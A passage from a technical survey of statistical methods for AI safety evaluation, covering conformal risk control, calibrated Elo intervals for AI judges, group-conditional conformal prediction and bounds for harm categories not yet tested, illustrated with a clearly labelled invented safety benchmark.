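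This stronger guarantee needs more data. To have 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90%, an analyst needs 29 cases instead of 9. For coverage of at least 95%, the minimum is 59 instead of 19. The same calculation gives the 59 clean items needed to show that a failure rate is below 5%. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes how to use the Beta distribution to find the required number of cases for any confidence level.

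### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction to errors that are a matter of degree, where the aim is to limit the expected loss. For example, suppose a filter blocks harmful messages in a model's conversations, and a setting λ controls how strict it is. The loss for a conversation could be the share of its harmful messages that the filter misses.

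Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss for conversation i, which is never more than B and never increases as the filter gets stricter. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

[L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B]/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new conversation is then at most α. To see why, suppose someone also knew the new conversation's loss and chose the smallest setting λ′ that kept the average loss over all n + 1 conversations at or below α. This choice would not depend on which conversation was new, so under exchangeability the new conversation's expected loss at λ′ would be at most α. In practice the new loss is unknown, so the method uses the worst possible value, B, in its place. This makes its setting at least as strict as λ′, so the loss is no higher than it would be at λ′. If the loss is 1 for an outcome outside the conformal set and 0 otherwise, the method reduces to split conformal prediction.

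A bound on the expected loss is much weaker than a high-probability bound on the failure rate. Suppose a filter is tested on 50 conversations with one harmful message each, so every loss is 0 or 1, and the limit on expected loss is 10%. Conformal risk control allows a setting with four misses, because (4 + 1)/51 = 9.8%. But if the filter's setting were fixed in advance, four misses in 50 would give an exact one-sided 95% upper bound of 17.4% on the miss rate. A developer who wanted 95% confidence that the miss rate was below 10% could accept at most one miss.

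Conformal risk control allows the miss rate to exceed 10% for some calibration sets if it is low enough for others, whereas a high-probability bound limits how often the miss rate exceeds 10%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 medical images to calibrate software that marks polyps, with a limit of 10% on the average share of polyp pixels missed, and tested it on another 781 images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87%, as the theory predicts. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so if the results were roughly normal, about 45% of the splits had a miss rate above 10%. Part of this variation comes from the test images rather than the calibration. A developer who calibrates one filter and then uses it for millions of conversations would probably prefer the high-probability bound, because a limit on the average over many calibrations can be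 exceeded in any single one.

The guarantee also fails if a stricter setting can increase the loss in some cases. For example, stronger safety instructions might make a model refuse some harmful requests it used to answer but answer others it used to refuse. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then be arbitrarily close to B, however low the limit. They restore the guarantee by replacing each loss with the highest loss at that setting or any stricter one, but this is useful only if stricter settings increase the loss by small amounts. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead bases the guarantee on stability, which roughly means that leaving one case out of the calibration has little effect on the loss.

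### Intervals for a new model's Elo rating

Elo ratings rank AI models by head-to-head comparisons. On the website Chatbot Arena, people see two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Collecting enough votes for a new model is expensive, so developers often use another AI model as the judge. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) uses split conformal prediction to estimate how far an AI judge's rating might be from the rating human votes would give.

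They had human votes for 55 models and asked eight AI judges to score about 25,000 comparisons each. For each model, they calculated one rating from the judge's scores and another from human votes. The nonconformity score was

|judge rating − human rating| / SE,

where SE is the standard error of the judge rating, from a bootstrap over the model's comparisons. The interval for a new model is its judge rating ± q × SE, so it is wider for models whose ratings are less precise. The bootstrap alone would not be enough, because a judge that consistently favours some models does so in every resample. The conformal threshold takes this bias into account because it comes from the actual differences between judge and human ratings.

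Kargi and Salinas used 27 models for calibration and 28 for testing, and repeated this with five random splits. With a target of 90% coverage, they compared two ways of using the judge's scores:

| Use of the judge's scores | Average rating error | Median interval width, by judge | Coverage, by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each comparison as a win, tie or loss | 45.9 points | 132 to 261 points | 88.6% to 97.9% |
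| Convert the score gap into a probability of winning | 17.9 points | 74 to 143 points | 92.1% to 96.4% |

The second method gives much narrower intervals because it distinguishes narrow wins from clear ones. Even so, a 74-point interval is wide enough to matter, because a model rated 74 points above another should win about 60% of their comparisons.

The coverage figures are compatible with the guarantee but don't test it precisely. With 27 calibration models, k is 26, so the theoretical coverage is 26/28, or 93%, rather than 90%. Each test set had only 28 models, so the measured coverage in one split would vary by about 7 points by chance. Averaging over five splits reduces this variation only a little, because they all reuse the same 55 models. The differences in coverage between judges therefore mean very little.

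The exchangeable units here are models, and the guarantee covers the Elo rating that a new model would get from human votes, not the underlying skill which that rating only estimates. Coverage of 90% is also not guaranteed for the strongest models. When Kargi and Salinas counted only wins, ties and losses, all eight judges tended to rate strong models too high and weak models too low compared with human votes.

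This bias could be a problem for a developer whose new model is stronger than most of the calibration set. In a test that calibrated on earlier models and predicted later ones, average coverage was 77.8% with win-tie-loss labels and 93.0% with probabilities. Even with probabilities, coverage fell to 71.2% and 82.4% when Kargi and Salinas reused the original threshold on two other collections of comparisons.

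These ratings measure which answers people prefer, not which are safe. But a developer could use the same design to predict a resource-intensive safety score from one that takes fewer resources, if it had both scores for enough earlier models.

### Certifying the answers of an AI agent

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) uses items as the exchangeable units. The method needs only a model's answers, not access to its internal workings. It samples 10 answers to each question, groups those that mean the same thing, and ranks the groups from largest to smallest. The nonconformity score is the rank of the correct answer, which is 1 if it is the most common answer and infinite if the model never gives it.

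The conformal threshold then determines how many answers to report for a new question. With a threshold of 2, the method reports the two most common answers. The method guarantees a probability of at least 90% that the reported set contains an acceptable answer to a new question from the same source. Although the paper is about AI agents, its experiments use single questions and answers.

Mouzouni tested GPT-4.1 on five benchmarks, using half of the chosen items for calibration and half for testing. The paper also proposes a "reliability level", the number of calibration items where the most common answer was correct, divided by n + 1.

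| Benchmark | Test items | Coverage of the answer sets (target 90%) | Reliability level | Test accuracy of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 409 | 97.6% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 500 | 95.6% | 94.6% | 95.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 500 | 83.8% | 83.4% | 79.8% |
| BigBench (film recommendations) | 125 | 79.2% | 75.4% | 76.8% |
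| HumanEval (programming) | 82 | 70.7% | 69.9% | 64.6% |

Coverage fell below the 90% target on three of the five benchmarks. On those three, the model gave no correct answer to between 15% and 27% of the test questions, even in 20 attempts. If more than about 10% of calibration items have an infinite score, the threshold is also infinite, and the only valid set contains every possible answer. The experiments instead limited the sets to answers the model had given, so the guarantee no longer applied, as Mouzouni acknowledges.

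He also reports coverage above 96% on questions the model could solve. This high coverage is not surprising, because the figure excludes questions for which no correct answer was available to include. The MMLU result is also uncertain, because two other tables in the paper give coverage of about 98% for the same model and benchmark, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Mouzouni's reliability level is an estimate of how often the most common answer will be correct, with a very small downward adjustment, so it will be above the true accuracy almost half the time. Mouzouni describes it as a lower bound, but the conformal guarantee requires the analyst to choose the level in advance, and here the level comes from the calibration results.

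On MMLU and HumanEval, the reliability level was higher than the accuracy on the test items, but chance could easily explain the differences. For HumanEval, the reliability level was 69.9% and the test accuracy was 64.6%. The calibration result was 58 correct out of 82, which gives an exact one-sided 95% lower bound on accuracy of about 61%, and the test accuracy is above that bound.

The same formula would give category B2 a reliability level of 50/51, which implies a failure rate of 2.0%, whereas the exact 95% upper bound is 5.8%.

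Answer sets also seem less useful for safety than for mathematics. A set that contains the right answer to a mathematics problem narrows the possibilities. But a set of responses to a harmful request counts as covered if it includes one acceptable response, such as a refusal, even if it also includes working instructions for making a weapon. A safety claim would need a different guarantee, that every response in the set is acceptable, and this would require a different nonconformity score.

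## Can a conformal guarantee hold within every category?

A conformal guarantee can hold within every category if the testers fix the list of categories in advance and have enough calibration cases in each one. The basic method guarantees only marginal coverage, which is an average over all cases and can be high even if the conformal sets are almost always wrong in one category.

### What a 95% average allows

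If category j has a share sⱼ of the cases and coverage cⱼ, marginal coverage is Σ sⱼcⱼ. When this average is 1 − α, misses make up a share α of all cases. If they all fall in category j, its coverage is 1 − α/sⱼ, the lowest it can be. For a 95% guarantee, this minimum is 87.5% for A1, which has 40% of the items, and 50% for A2, which has 10%. It is zero for B2 and B3, which have 5% each.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25. Similarly, suppose the model in the invented evaluation failed 49 of B3's 50 items and passed everything else. That makes 951 passes, exactly the rank needed for a 95% guarantee, so the conformal set for every new item would contain only "pass". For new B3 items, that set would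 be wrong about 98% of the time.

If coverage is at least 95% in every category, and the categories do not overlap, then it is also at least 95% for any mixture of them. If cⱼ is the coverage in category j and uⱼ is that category's share of the mixture, the mixture's coverage is Σ uⱼcⱼ ≥ 0.95 Σ uⱼ = 0.95, because the shares sum to 1. The mixture can be a domain, the whole test, or the requests that a product's users send, if they are the same kinds of requests in different proportions.

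A marginal guarantee holds only for the original proportions of the types. With the evaluation's actual results, the set containing only "pass" is right for 96.3% of the test items. It would be right for only 92.6% for the product from the first section, with 60% type B3 and 10% of each other type.

This argument is about the outcomes of single cases. It does not turn 95% intervals for the category scores into a 95% interval for the total score.

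### A threshold for each category

Mondrian conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, runs the conformal procedure separately in each category. It compares a new case only with calibration cases from the same category, so the usual ranking argument applies within that category. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) reports that this gives exact coverage in finite samples but requires categories that do not overlap.

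In the invented evaluation, each item again has a nonconformity score of 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure. With 95% coverage as the target, the two approaches give these sets:

| Category | Passes / items | Set with one threshold for all | Its coverage at the observed rate | Passes needed for a "pass" set of its own | Set with its own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 380/400 | pass | 95% | 381 | pass or fail |
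| A2 | 92/100 | pass | 92% | 96 | pass or fail |
| B1 | 396/400 | pass | 99% | 381 | pass |
| B2 | 50/50 | pass | 100% | 49 | pass |
| B3 | 45/50 | pass | 90% | 49 | pass or fail |

The sets for A1, A2 and B3 are now valid but give no information. More informative sets would need a better nonconformity score, such as one from a classifier that predicts which prompts are likely to cause a failure.

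*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that categories can also depend on the outcome. This matters for safety because a set containing only "pass" covers 96.3% of outcomes overall but misses all 37 failures. If the testers calibrated passes and failures separately, every set would include "fail".

The main drawback is the need for more calibration data. Each category needs at least 19 cases for a 95% guarantee, so five categories need at least 95 in total (or 495 for a 99% guarantee). If no scores are tied, a category with only 19 calibration cases has a 14% chance of coverage below 90%. The chance is 3% with 50 cases and practically zero with 400.

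If the calibration cases are earlier models, the testers do not have to divide them among the categories, because each model has a score in every category. The same 19 models can calibrate a 95% interval for a new model's A1 score and another for its B3 score. But a Bonferroni correction would require 99 models for all five intervals to hold at once with 95% probability.

Another option is a single, much stricter threshold. Barber and colleagues show that marginal coverage of 1 − αδ guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α in every group with a share of at least δ. To guarantee coverage in B3 this way, marginal coverage would have to be 99.75%, which requires at least 399 calibration cases and usually makes the sets much wider in every category.

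### Why coverage cannot hold for every prompt

Testers cannot usefully extend the guarantee to 95% coverage for each individual prompt if inputs vary continuously and the guarantee must hold for all possible distributions. Any method that did this would produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input, according to a theorem of Vovk and of Lei and Wasserman that Barber and colleagues restate.

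This is because an exact input almost never appears twice, and without further assumptions, the results for nearby inputs do not limit the result for a given input. Language models can respond very differently to similar inputs, as Angell and colleagues found when they reworded harmful requests.

Prompts are discrete, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. But treating each prompt as its own category would require at least 19 calibration runs of that prompt, which is impossible for prompts nobody has seen before.

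Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker goal, 95% coverage in every possible subgroup that contains at least 10% of the cases. They proved that no method can do meaningfully better than the crude solution of raising marginal coverage to 99.5%. Requiring coverage in every possible subgroup is still too demanding, because that includes groups nobody would think to define, such as one containing only the prompts where the sets tend to be wrong.

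A finite list of categories avoids the problem because the categories recur. The calibration set contains other B3 items, and a new B3 item is exchangeable with them. But the testers must choose the list before they look at the errors. If they notice that the prediction sets fail on prompts about, say, forged prescriptions and then define a category for those prompts, the original guarantee does not cover the new category, and they would need new calibration cases.

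### Overlapping categories

Test prompts often belong to several groups at once. Suppose each prompt has one of five harm categories, one of seven languages and one of four attack styles. Mondrian prediction would need a separate threshold for each of the 140 combinations, and so at least 2,660 calibration cases for a 95% guarantee. The method of Gibbs and colleagues can use the 16 groups directly.

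They start from the fact that exact coverage at every input x is equivalent to

E[f(X)(1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0 for every function f,

where C(X) is the conformal set and 1{…} is 1 if the outcome Y is in the set and 0 otherwise. They then require this only for a chosen class of functions. If the class contains only constants, the result is marginal coverage. If it contains all weighted sums of group indicators (functions that are 1 inside a group and 0 outside), the result is coverage within each group.

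The threshold becomes a sum with one term for each group, g(x) = Σ β_G 1{x ∈ G}. For a fraud prompt in Spanish that uses role-play, it is the sum of the terms for fraud, Spanish and role-play. The procedure works as follows:

1. Add the new case to the calibration set with a possible outcome, and calculate its nonconformity score as if that outcome were true.
2. Choose the terms β_G that minimise the total loss over all n + 1 cases. A case with score S and threshold g has a loss of (1 − α)(S − g) if S is above g, and α(g − S) otherwise.
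3. Keep the outcome in the set if its score is at or below the fitted threshold.
4. Repeat for the other possible outcomes. (Gibbs and colleagues give a faster algorithm that avoids refitting for each one.)

For 95% coverage, a threshold that is one unit too low adds 19 times as much to the loss as one that is one unit too high. At the minimum, no small change to any β_G reduces the loss, so about 95% of the scores in each group are at or below their thresholds. The new case enters the fit in the same way as the others, so it also has about a 95% chance of being at or below its threshold.

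Coverage in each group is at least 1 − α. If the scores have a continuous distribution, it is also at most

1 − α + (number of groups)/[(n + 1)P(G)],

where P(G) is the group's share of cases. With 16 groups and 1,000 calibration cases, the last term is 32 percentage points for a group with a 5% share. Coverage there could therefore be anywhere from 95% to 100%, and the sets could be wider than necessary. A randomised version gives exactly 95% in every group. If there are more independent groups than calibration cases, every set contains all possible outcomes.

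An earlier method by Jung and colleagues fits the thresholds without the new case. Gibbs and colleagues compared it with their own method in simulations. With 5 to 10 terms per 100 calibration cases, the earlier method's coverage was noticeably too low, while the coverage of Gibbs and colleagues' method stayed close to the target.

The guarantee applies only to the groups that the testers list. If they list Spanish prompts and fraud prompts, the guarantee does not extend to Spanish fraud prompts unless they list that combination too. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* extends the approach to overlapping groups that depend on outcomes, and *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) applies conformal risk control to overlapping groups.

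### Filtering the claims in a model's answers

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, adapt this approach to text written by language models. A model splits a response into claims, and a scoring function estimates how likely each is to be true. A filter then deletes the claims that score below a threshold, which depends on the groups the prompt belongs to. The nonconformity score of a response is the lowest threshold that would make its filtered version acceptable.

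"Acceptable" can mean that L ≤ λ, where L is any loss, such as the number of false claims, and λ is a limit. The probability that L ≤ λ is then 1 − α in each group. The method assumes that an empty response has a loss of zero and that deleting claims never increases the loss.

Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. They let the filter leave up to three false claims in each biography because the scores identified false claims too poorly for a stricter limit to be useful. They grouped the people by page views and repeated the test 200 times, using 5,890 biographies for calibration and 2,500 for testing.

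With a single threshold, the error rate depended on how popular the page was. The group method made it accurate regardless of popularity by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. The least-viewed group had only 1.5% of the biographies, or about 88 calibration cases.

The other experiment used medical questions and allowed no unsupported claims. With a 90% guarantee, the filter kept only 24% of the claims on average, or 39% after the researchers trained a better combination of scoring functions. They then let the guarantee vary so that most answers would keep at least 70% of their claims. The stated probabilities of a fully supported answer ranged from about 50% to 85% and closely matched the observed frequencies. A varying guarantee seems a poor choice for safety, because it would be weakest for the prompts where the model is least reliable.

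Language models also judged whether the claims were true, so the guarantees are for agreement with those judgements. Cherian and colleagues suggest that the loss could measure toxic or discriminatory content instead, but they did not test this. The assumption about deletions might not hold for that loss, because removing a warning from a response could make the rest more harmful.

### A tree of groups

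*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) studies models that can decline to answer when they are uncertain. The goal is to keep the error rate among answered questions at or below 10% in every group, with 95% confidence that this holds for all groups at once. The groups form a tree, with all questions at the top, then subject domains, then three difficulty levels within each domain.

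For each group, the method tries 100 thresholds on the model's uncertainty. It takes the most permissive one for which the exact upper bound on the error rate, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of groups, is at most 10%. For a new question, the method starts with the threshold of the most specific group. If that group has no valid threshold, or the model is too uncertain to meet it, the method moves up the tree to the next larger group. If no threshold allows an answer, the model declines. The researchers calibrate each larger group only on questions that its subgroups did not answer, since those are the questions the larger group will handle.

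The method ignores groups with fewer than 30 calibration questions. This limit would be about right for a single group, which needs 29 answers without an error to get a bound below 10%. With five groups, the correction raises the requirement to 44, so a group with 30 to 43 questions meets the size limit but cannot get a valid threshold.

The main test used 1,172 science questions from the ARC Challenge benchmark and 500 random splits into calibration and test halves:

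| Model | Splits with over 10% errors, one threshold | Splits with over 10% errors, tree | Questions answered, one threshold | Questions answered, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11.0% | 0% | 84.9% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.0% | 0% | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.4% | 3.0% | 29.4% | 8.4% |

These violation rates are for the overall error rate. In the worst difficulty group, the tree's error rate exceeded 10% in 1.0% to 2.4% of splits.

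The single threshold should have exceeded the limit in at most 5% of splits. Salem and colleagues attribute the excess to the small calibration sets, but exact bounds are valid at any sample size. A more likely explanation is that the method chooses the most permissive of 100 thresholds without correcting for that choice. Sampling error in the test halves probably contributes too.

In another experiment, the calibration questions were one-third easy, one-third medium and one-third hard, but half of the test questions were hard. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of splits for Qwen, 32% for Llama and 15% for Gemma. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level (and no tree), those shares fell to 0%, 0% and 11%.

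Much of the tree's advantage comes from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues tightened a single threshold until it answered as many questions as the tree, the threshold controlled errors in the worst group about equally well in five of six comparisons. The tree's remaining advantage is that it finds a suitable strictness automatically.

The experiments give little evidence about trees with several domains, because ARC has only one. The tree consisted of the whole test and three difficulty levels. Those levels were based on the same uncertainty score that the thresholds use, so having more hard questions meant having more questions with high uncertainty. When Salem and colleagues repeated the mixture experiment with difficulty levels from a different model's scores, a single threshold still exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of splits.

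MMLU-Pro, a harder test that covers many academic subjects, has a real domain level. But Qwen and Gemma were wrong on more than 56% of its questions and answered almost none of them under the 10% limit. Llama answered about 2.7% of them with the tree.

The version of the method used in these experiments also has no unconditional proof, because it uses the same data to calibrate the subgroups and to decide which questions to leave for the larger groups. A version with separate data for each level answered 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points fewer ARC questions.

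Moving up the tree also weakens the protection for small categories. If B3 had no valid threshold, its questions would use domain B's threshold, which controls only the average error rate over the questions left in that domain. B3's own error rate could then be well above the limit. If a category is dangerous, it would be safer to decline its questions.

### Use with safety categories

The results on mixtures and separate thresholds do not depend on what the categories represent, so they also apply to types of harm. For example, a developer could use a tree of thresholds to decide when a filter should block a response, and count each harmful response that gets through as an error.

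Safety limits would usually be much stricter than 10%, though, and would need more data. The invented evaluation has eight groups if the total, both domains and all five categories each get a threshold. With the Bonferroni correction, each group would need at least 49 released responses without an error for a limit of 10%, 99 for 5%, and 505 for 1%. B2's 50 items would only just be enough for the 10% limit.

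User requests, unlike test prompts, don't come with category labels, so a classifier would have to assign them. A misclassified fraud request would get the wrong threshold. If the same classifier also labels the calibration cases, the guarantee holds for the requests it labels as fraud, which may not include all fraud requests.

A filter can also meet any limit on harmful responses by blocking everything in a category. Salem and colleagues measure the worst group's excess errors, but this measure leaves out groups with no answers, so they also report the share of questions answered. The developer of a safety filter would likewise need to report how many harmless requests it blocks in each category.

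Neither Salem and colleagues nor Cherian and colleagues tested harm categories, refusals of dangerous requests or prompts written by attackers. Their error limits would also be too loose for many harms, so it is still unclear how many useful responses a filter could release under a 1% limit in every category.

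## What can be said about categories that were not tested?

The guarantees in the previous section cover only the categories on the testers' list. Readers of a safety score often want to know how the model would behave with other kinds of harm. The relationship between the tested and untested categories determines whether the results provide any evidence about those harms.

### Fixed or sampled categories

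The interval of 4.8% ± 2.0 for the category average in the invented evaluation treats the five categories as fixed. This is right if only those five matter, perhaps because a company's policy prohibits exactly five uses.

Now suppose they are a random sample from a large population of possible harms, and the estimand is the average over that population. A repeat of the test would then have different categories as well as different items. If the true category rates have a variance of τ² in the population, and the test has J categories with n items each,

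Var(category average) = [τ² + E(p(1 − p))/n]/J.

This formula has the same form as Miller's for repeated runs, with categories in place of items and items in place of runs. Adding items to each category reduces only the term that contains n, so the variance cannot fall below τ²/J, however many there are.

The five observed rates have a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. Sampling error explains about 29% of their variance, which leaves an estimated τ of 3.7 points. With so few categories, the interval should use Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom. This gives 4.8% ± 5.4 points, or 0% to about 10%. The table shows the half-widths for other designs, in percentage points, if the average rate and τ stayed the same.

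| Design | Categories fixed | Categories a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| The present 1,000 items in five categories | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| Five categories with 200 items each | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| Five categories with 10,000 items each | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| 20 categories with 50 items each | 1.3 | 2.2 |

Testing fifty times as many items in the same categories would barely narrow the interval for a claim about untested harms, but spreading the same 1,000 items over 20 categories would more than halve it.

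The right column depends on whether the population of interest contains clusters that are missing from the sample, which the results themselves do not show. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) gives an example in which the population has only 100 clusters and the sample includes all of them. The clustered standard errors are much larger than the ordinary ones, but the ordinary ones are correct. If the researchers had drawn the 100 clusters at random from a population of 1,000, the clustered errors would be correct instead.

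### A bound with a sampling part and a latent part

Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, derive a bound for benchmarks whose categories are a sample. They assume that the observations are infinitely exchangeable, meaning that the sequence could continue forever and remain exchangeable. By a theorem of de Finetti, such a sequence is equivalent to drawing a hidden distribution Θ at random and then drawing every observation independently from Θ. For a score f,

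f − E[f] = (f − E[f | Θ]) + (E[f | Θ] − E[f]).

The sampling fluctuation is the difference between the score and its expected value given Θ, and it shrinks as the number of observations grows. The remaining part, the latent fluctuation, comes from having drawn this Θ rather than another, so more observations from the same Θ do not reduce it.

The bound adds the two parts:

P(|f − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2σ²)), with σ² = ¼ Σ cᵢ² + σ²_latent.

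Here cᵢ is the most that observation i can change the score. The latent term is a variance proxy, meaning roughly that the latent fluctuation has tails no heavier than a normal distribution with that variance. Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives a half-width of 2.72σ.

For a benchmark with items in categories and categories in domains, the latent term itself has two parts:

σ² = ¼ Σ wⱼ²/nⱼ + Σ wⱼ²s²_d + σ²_domain.

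The sums run over the categories, and s²_d is the variance proxy for category rates within domain d. To estimate it, Lin and his coauthors assume that the rates in a domain follow a Beta(a, b) distribution and choose the a and b that best fit the number of correct answers in each category. They then use s²_d = 1/[4(a + b + 1)]. When the categories are more alike, a + b is larger and the proxy is smaller.

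They applied the bound to MMLU, which measures general knowledge, not safety. Six small open-weight models answered all 14,042 questions, which cover 57 subjects in four domains. Each model's score is the average of its 57 subject accuracies. The table gives the 95% half-widths for these scores in percentage points. The middle column of half-widths is a simple check, calculated as 1.96 times the published standard deviation between subjects, divided by √57.

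| Model | Score | Items independent | Subjects a sample, simple formula | Hierarchical bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 46.5% | 0.82 | 2.5 | 3.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.6% | 0.83 | 3.9 | 4.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.5% | 0.82 | 4.4 | 5.20 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3% | 0.82 | 3.0 | 4.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.5% | 0.75 | 4.0 | 5.26 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.4% | 0.72 | 3.2 | 4.70 |

The hierarchical half-widths are four to seven times as large as those calculated by treating items as independent. Most of the increase reflects real differences between subjects. Qwen3 8B, for example, answered 45% of questions correctly in its worst subject and 94% in its best. When Lin and colleagues split each subject's questions into random halves, the subject accuracies in the two halves correlated at 0.66 to 0.95 within domains, so the differences are not just noise. The rest of the increase arises because the bound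 is designed to be conservative, which makes it about 20% to 50% wider than the simple formula would give.

For safety scores, the bound would be much looser. Both ¼ and the Beta proxy allow for rates near 50%, where chance variation is greatest. If category failure rates follow Beta(2, 48), their standard deviation is 2.7 points, but the proxy gives 7.0. For the invented evaluation, the bound gives a category average of 4.8% ± 10.6 points, about twice the half-width from the t distribution.

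Lin and colleagues point out that one benchmark cannot prove exchangeability, and that their half-widths do not include the uncertainty in the fitted a and b. MMLU also contains faulty questions and labels, and its domains are coarse (biology and mathematics are both in STEM). Lin and colleagues treat the four domains as fixed, because four are too few to estimate how domains vary. The published half-widths therefore have no domain term, and they describe uncertainty about other subjects in the same domains, not about new domains. The invented evaluation has only two domains, so the same restriction would apply to it.

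### Estimating the full score from a random subset

The latent term disappears if the aim is only to estimate the score on a fixed test without running all of it. Suppose testers run n of the N items, chosen at random in advance. The error is the subset's average minus the full average. In this difference, each item in the subset has a weight of 1/n − 1/N and each other item has a weight of −1/N. The weights sum to zero, so a Θ that makes the model fail more often raises both averages equally in expectation and leaves the expected difference at zero. With 95% probability, the error is at most

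√[(N − n)/(2nN) × ln 40].

For 5,000 of MMLU's 14,042 questions (36%), the bound is 1.54 percentage points. The actual 95% errors averaged between 1.0 and 1.1 points across the six models, and the worst was 1.11. Lin and colleagues note that the method also works for the difference between two models on the same questions. Because the difference on each question can range from −1 to 1, the bound doubles to 3.1 points.

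This bound depends mostly on the random choice of items. Serfling's 1974 inequality gives almost the same bound for any fixed list of outcomes, without assuming that the items are exchangeable.

At low failure rates this bound is again too loose to be useful. For 200 random items from the invented evaluation, it is 8.6 points, while the actual 95% error would be about 2.3. Such a subset would also contain only about 10 items each from B2 and B3. Testers who want the category average would do better to draw a random subset within each category.

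### Predicting one item from a new category

Conformal prediction can also extend to new categories, but split conformal prediction on the pooled items is not valid there. Items in the same category tend to resemble each other, so an item from a new category is not exchangeable with the pooled items. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) developed several methods for such nested data in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*. These methods treat the categories as exchangeable with each other, and the items as exchangeable within each category.

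One method draws a single random item from each tested category. These items and a new one from an untested category are exchangeable, so the ordinary conformal procedure works, with one calibration case per tested category. But the method discards most of the data, and the result depends heavily on which items it draws. In one simulated dataset with 100 groups of 100 observations, the lower limit of a 90% interval ranged from −3.6 to −1.7 over repeated draws. Dunn and colleagues reduce this variation by drawing many times and combining the results.

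Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, use every item at once. Their method, hierarchical conformal prediction, works as follows for K calibration categories:

1. Give each category a total weight of 1/(K + 1), and divide it equally among the category's items.
2. Assign the remaining weight of 1/(K + 1) to an infinite nonconformity score, which stands for the new category.
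3. Set the threshold at the smallest score for which the scores up to that point have a total weight of at least 1 − α.

The coverage is at least 1 − α, and at most 2/(K + 1) higher if no scores are tied.

Lee and colleagues compared this method with three from Dunn and colleagues in simulations with a target of 80% coverage. They used half of the groups for calibration.

| Method | Coverage, 20 groups of 2 | Coverage, 100 groups of 5 | Average width, 100 groups |
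|---|---|---|---|
| One random observation per group | 81.8% | 80.5% | 3.85 |
| Hierarchical conformal prediction | 85.5% | 81.3% | 3.84 |
| Same, without the weight for the new group | 76.6% | 79.5% | 3.69 |
| An interval for each group, then one across groups | 89.4% | 96.3% | 6.34 |

Omitting the weight for the new group makes coverage too low when there are few groups. Building the interval in two stages, with half the permitted error in each, makes it much too wide.

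For the invented evaluation, each category has a weight of 1/6. The passes have a total weight of (0.95 + 0.92 + 0.99 + 1 + 0.90)/6 = 0.79, so a set containing only "pass" is possible only for guarantees up to 79%, although 96% of the items passed. At 90% or 95%, the threshold is infinite, so the set contains both outcomes. With the same average pass rate, a set containing only "pass" would need 18 categories for a 90% guarantee and 475 for a 95% guarantee, regardless of the number of items in each category.

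*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where a few observations from the new group are already available, for example, if a new type of attack appears and testers have written 15 prompts for it. The other groups are complete, but the size of the new one depends on when the analyst makes the prediction. The groups are therefore no longer exchangeable, so the analyst cannot simply add the new observations to the calibration set.

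The solution is to pick a random group with more observations than the new one, remove it from the calibration set, and assign its size to the new group. The method then uses half of the new group's observations to improve the predictions, and makes the same adjustment in every calibration group. The other half enters the calibration, and only the observations still missing from the new group get an infinite score.

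In a simulation with 20 reference groups of 21 observations each and a coverage target of 95%, Lee and colleagues' method always gave infinite intervals because it used only 10 groups for calibration. The new method gave finite intervals with 15 observations from the new group. With 20, the intervals were a quarter narrower and had 95% coverage.

Mallick and colleagues also predicted the incomes of recent immigrants in areas of California, with a target coverage of 90%. Using data from 20 people in the new area reduced the average interval width from about $531,000 to $175,000 and coverage from 98.3% to 93.8%.

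The guarantee holds only if a group's size is unrelated to its outcomes. This may not be true of safety tests, because testers often write more prompts for familiar harms, and developers have also trained against those harms. In the invented evaluation, the two categories with 400 items have an average failure rate of 3%, and the other three have an average of 6%.

### Predicting the new category's rate

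A guarantee for one item averages over the possible new categories, so it can hold even if one of them is dangerous. For example, a set containing only "pass" has 95.2% coverage if every category has a failure rate of 4.8%, but also if one category in 20 has a failure rate of 96% and the rest never fail.

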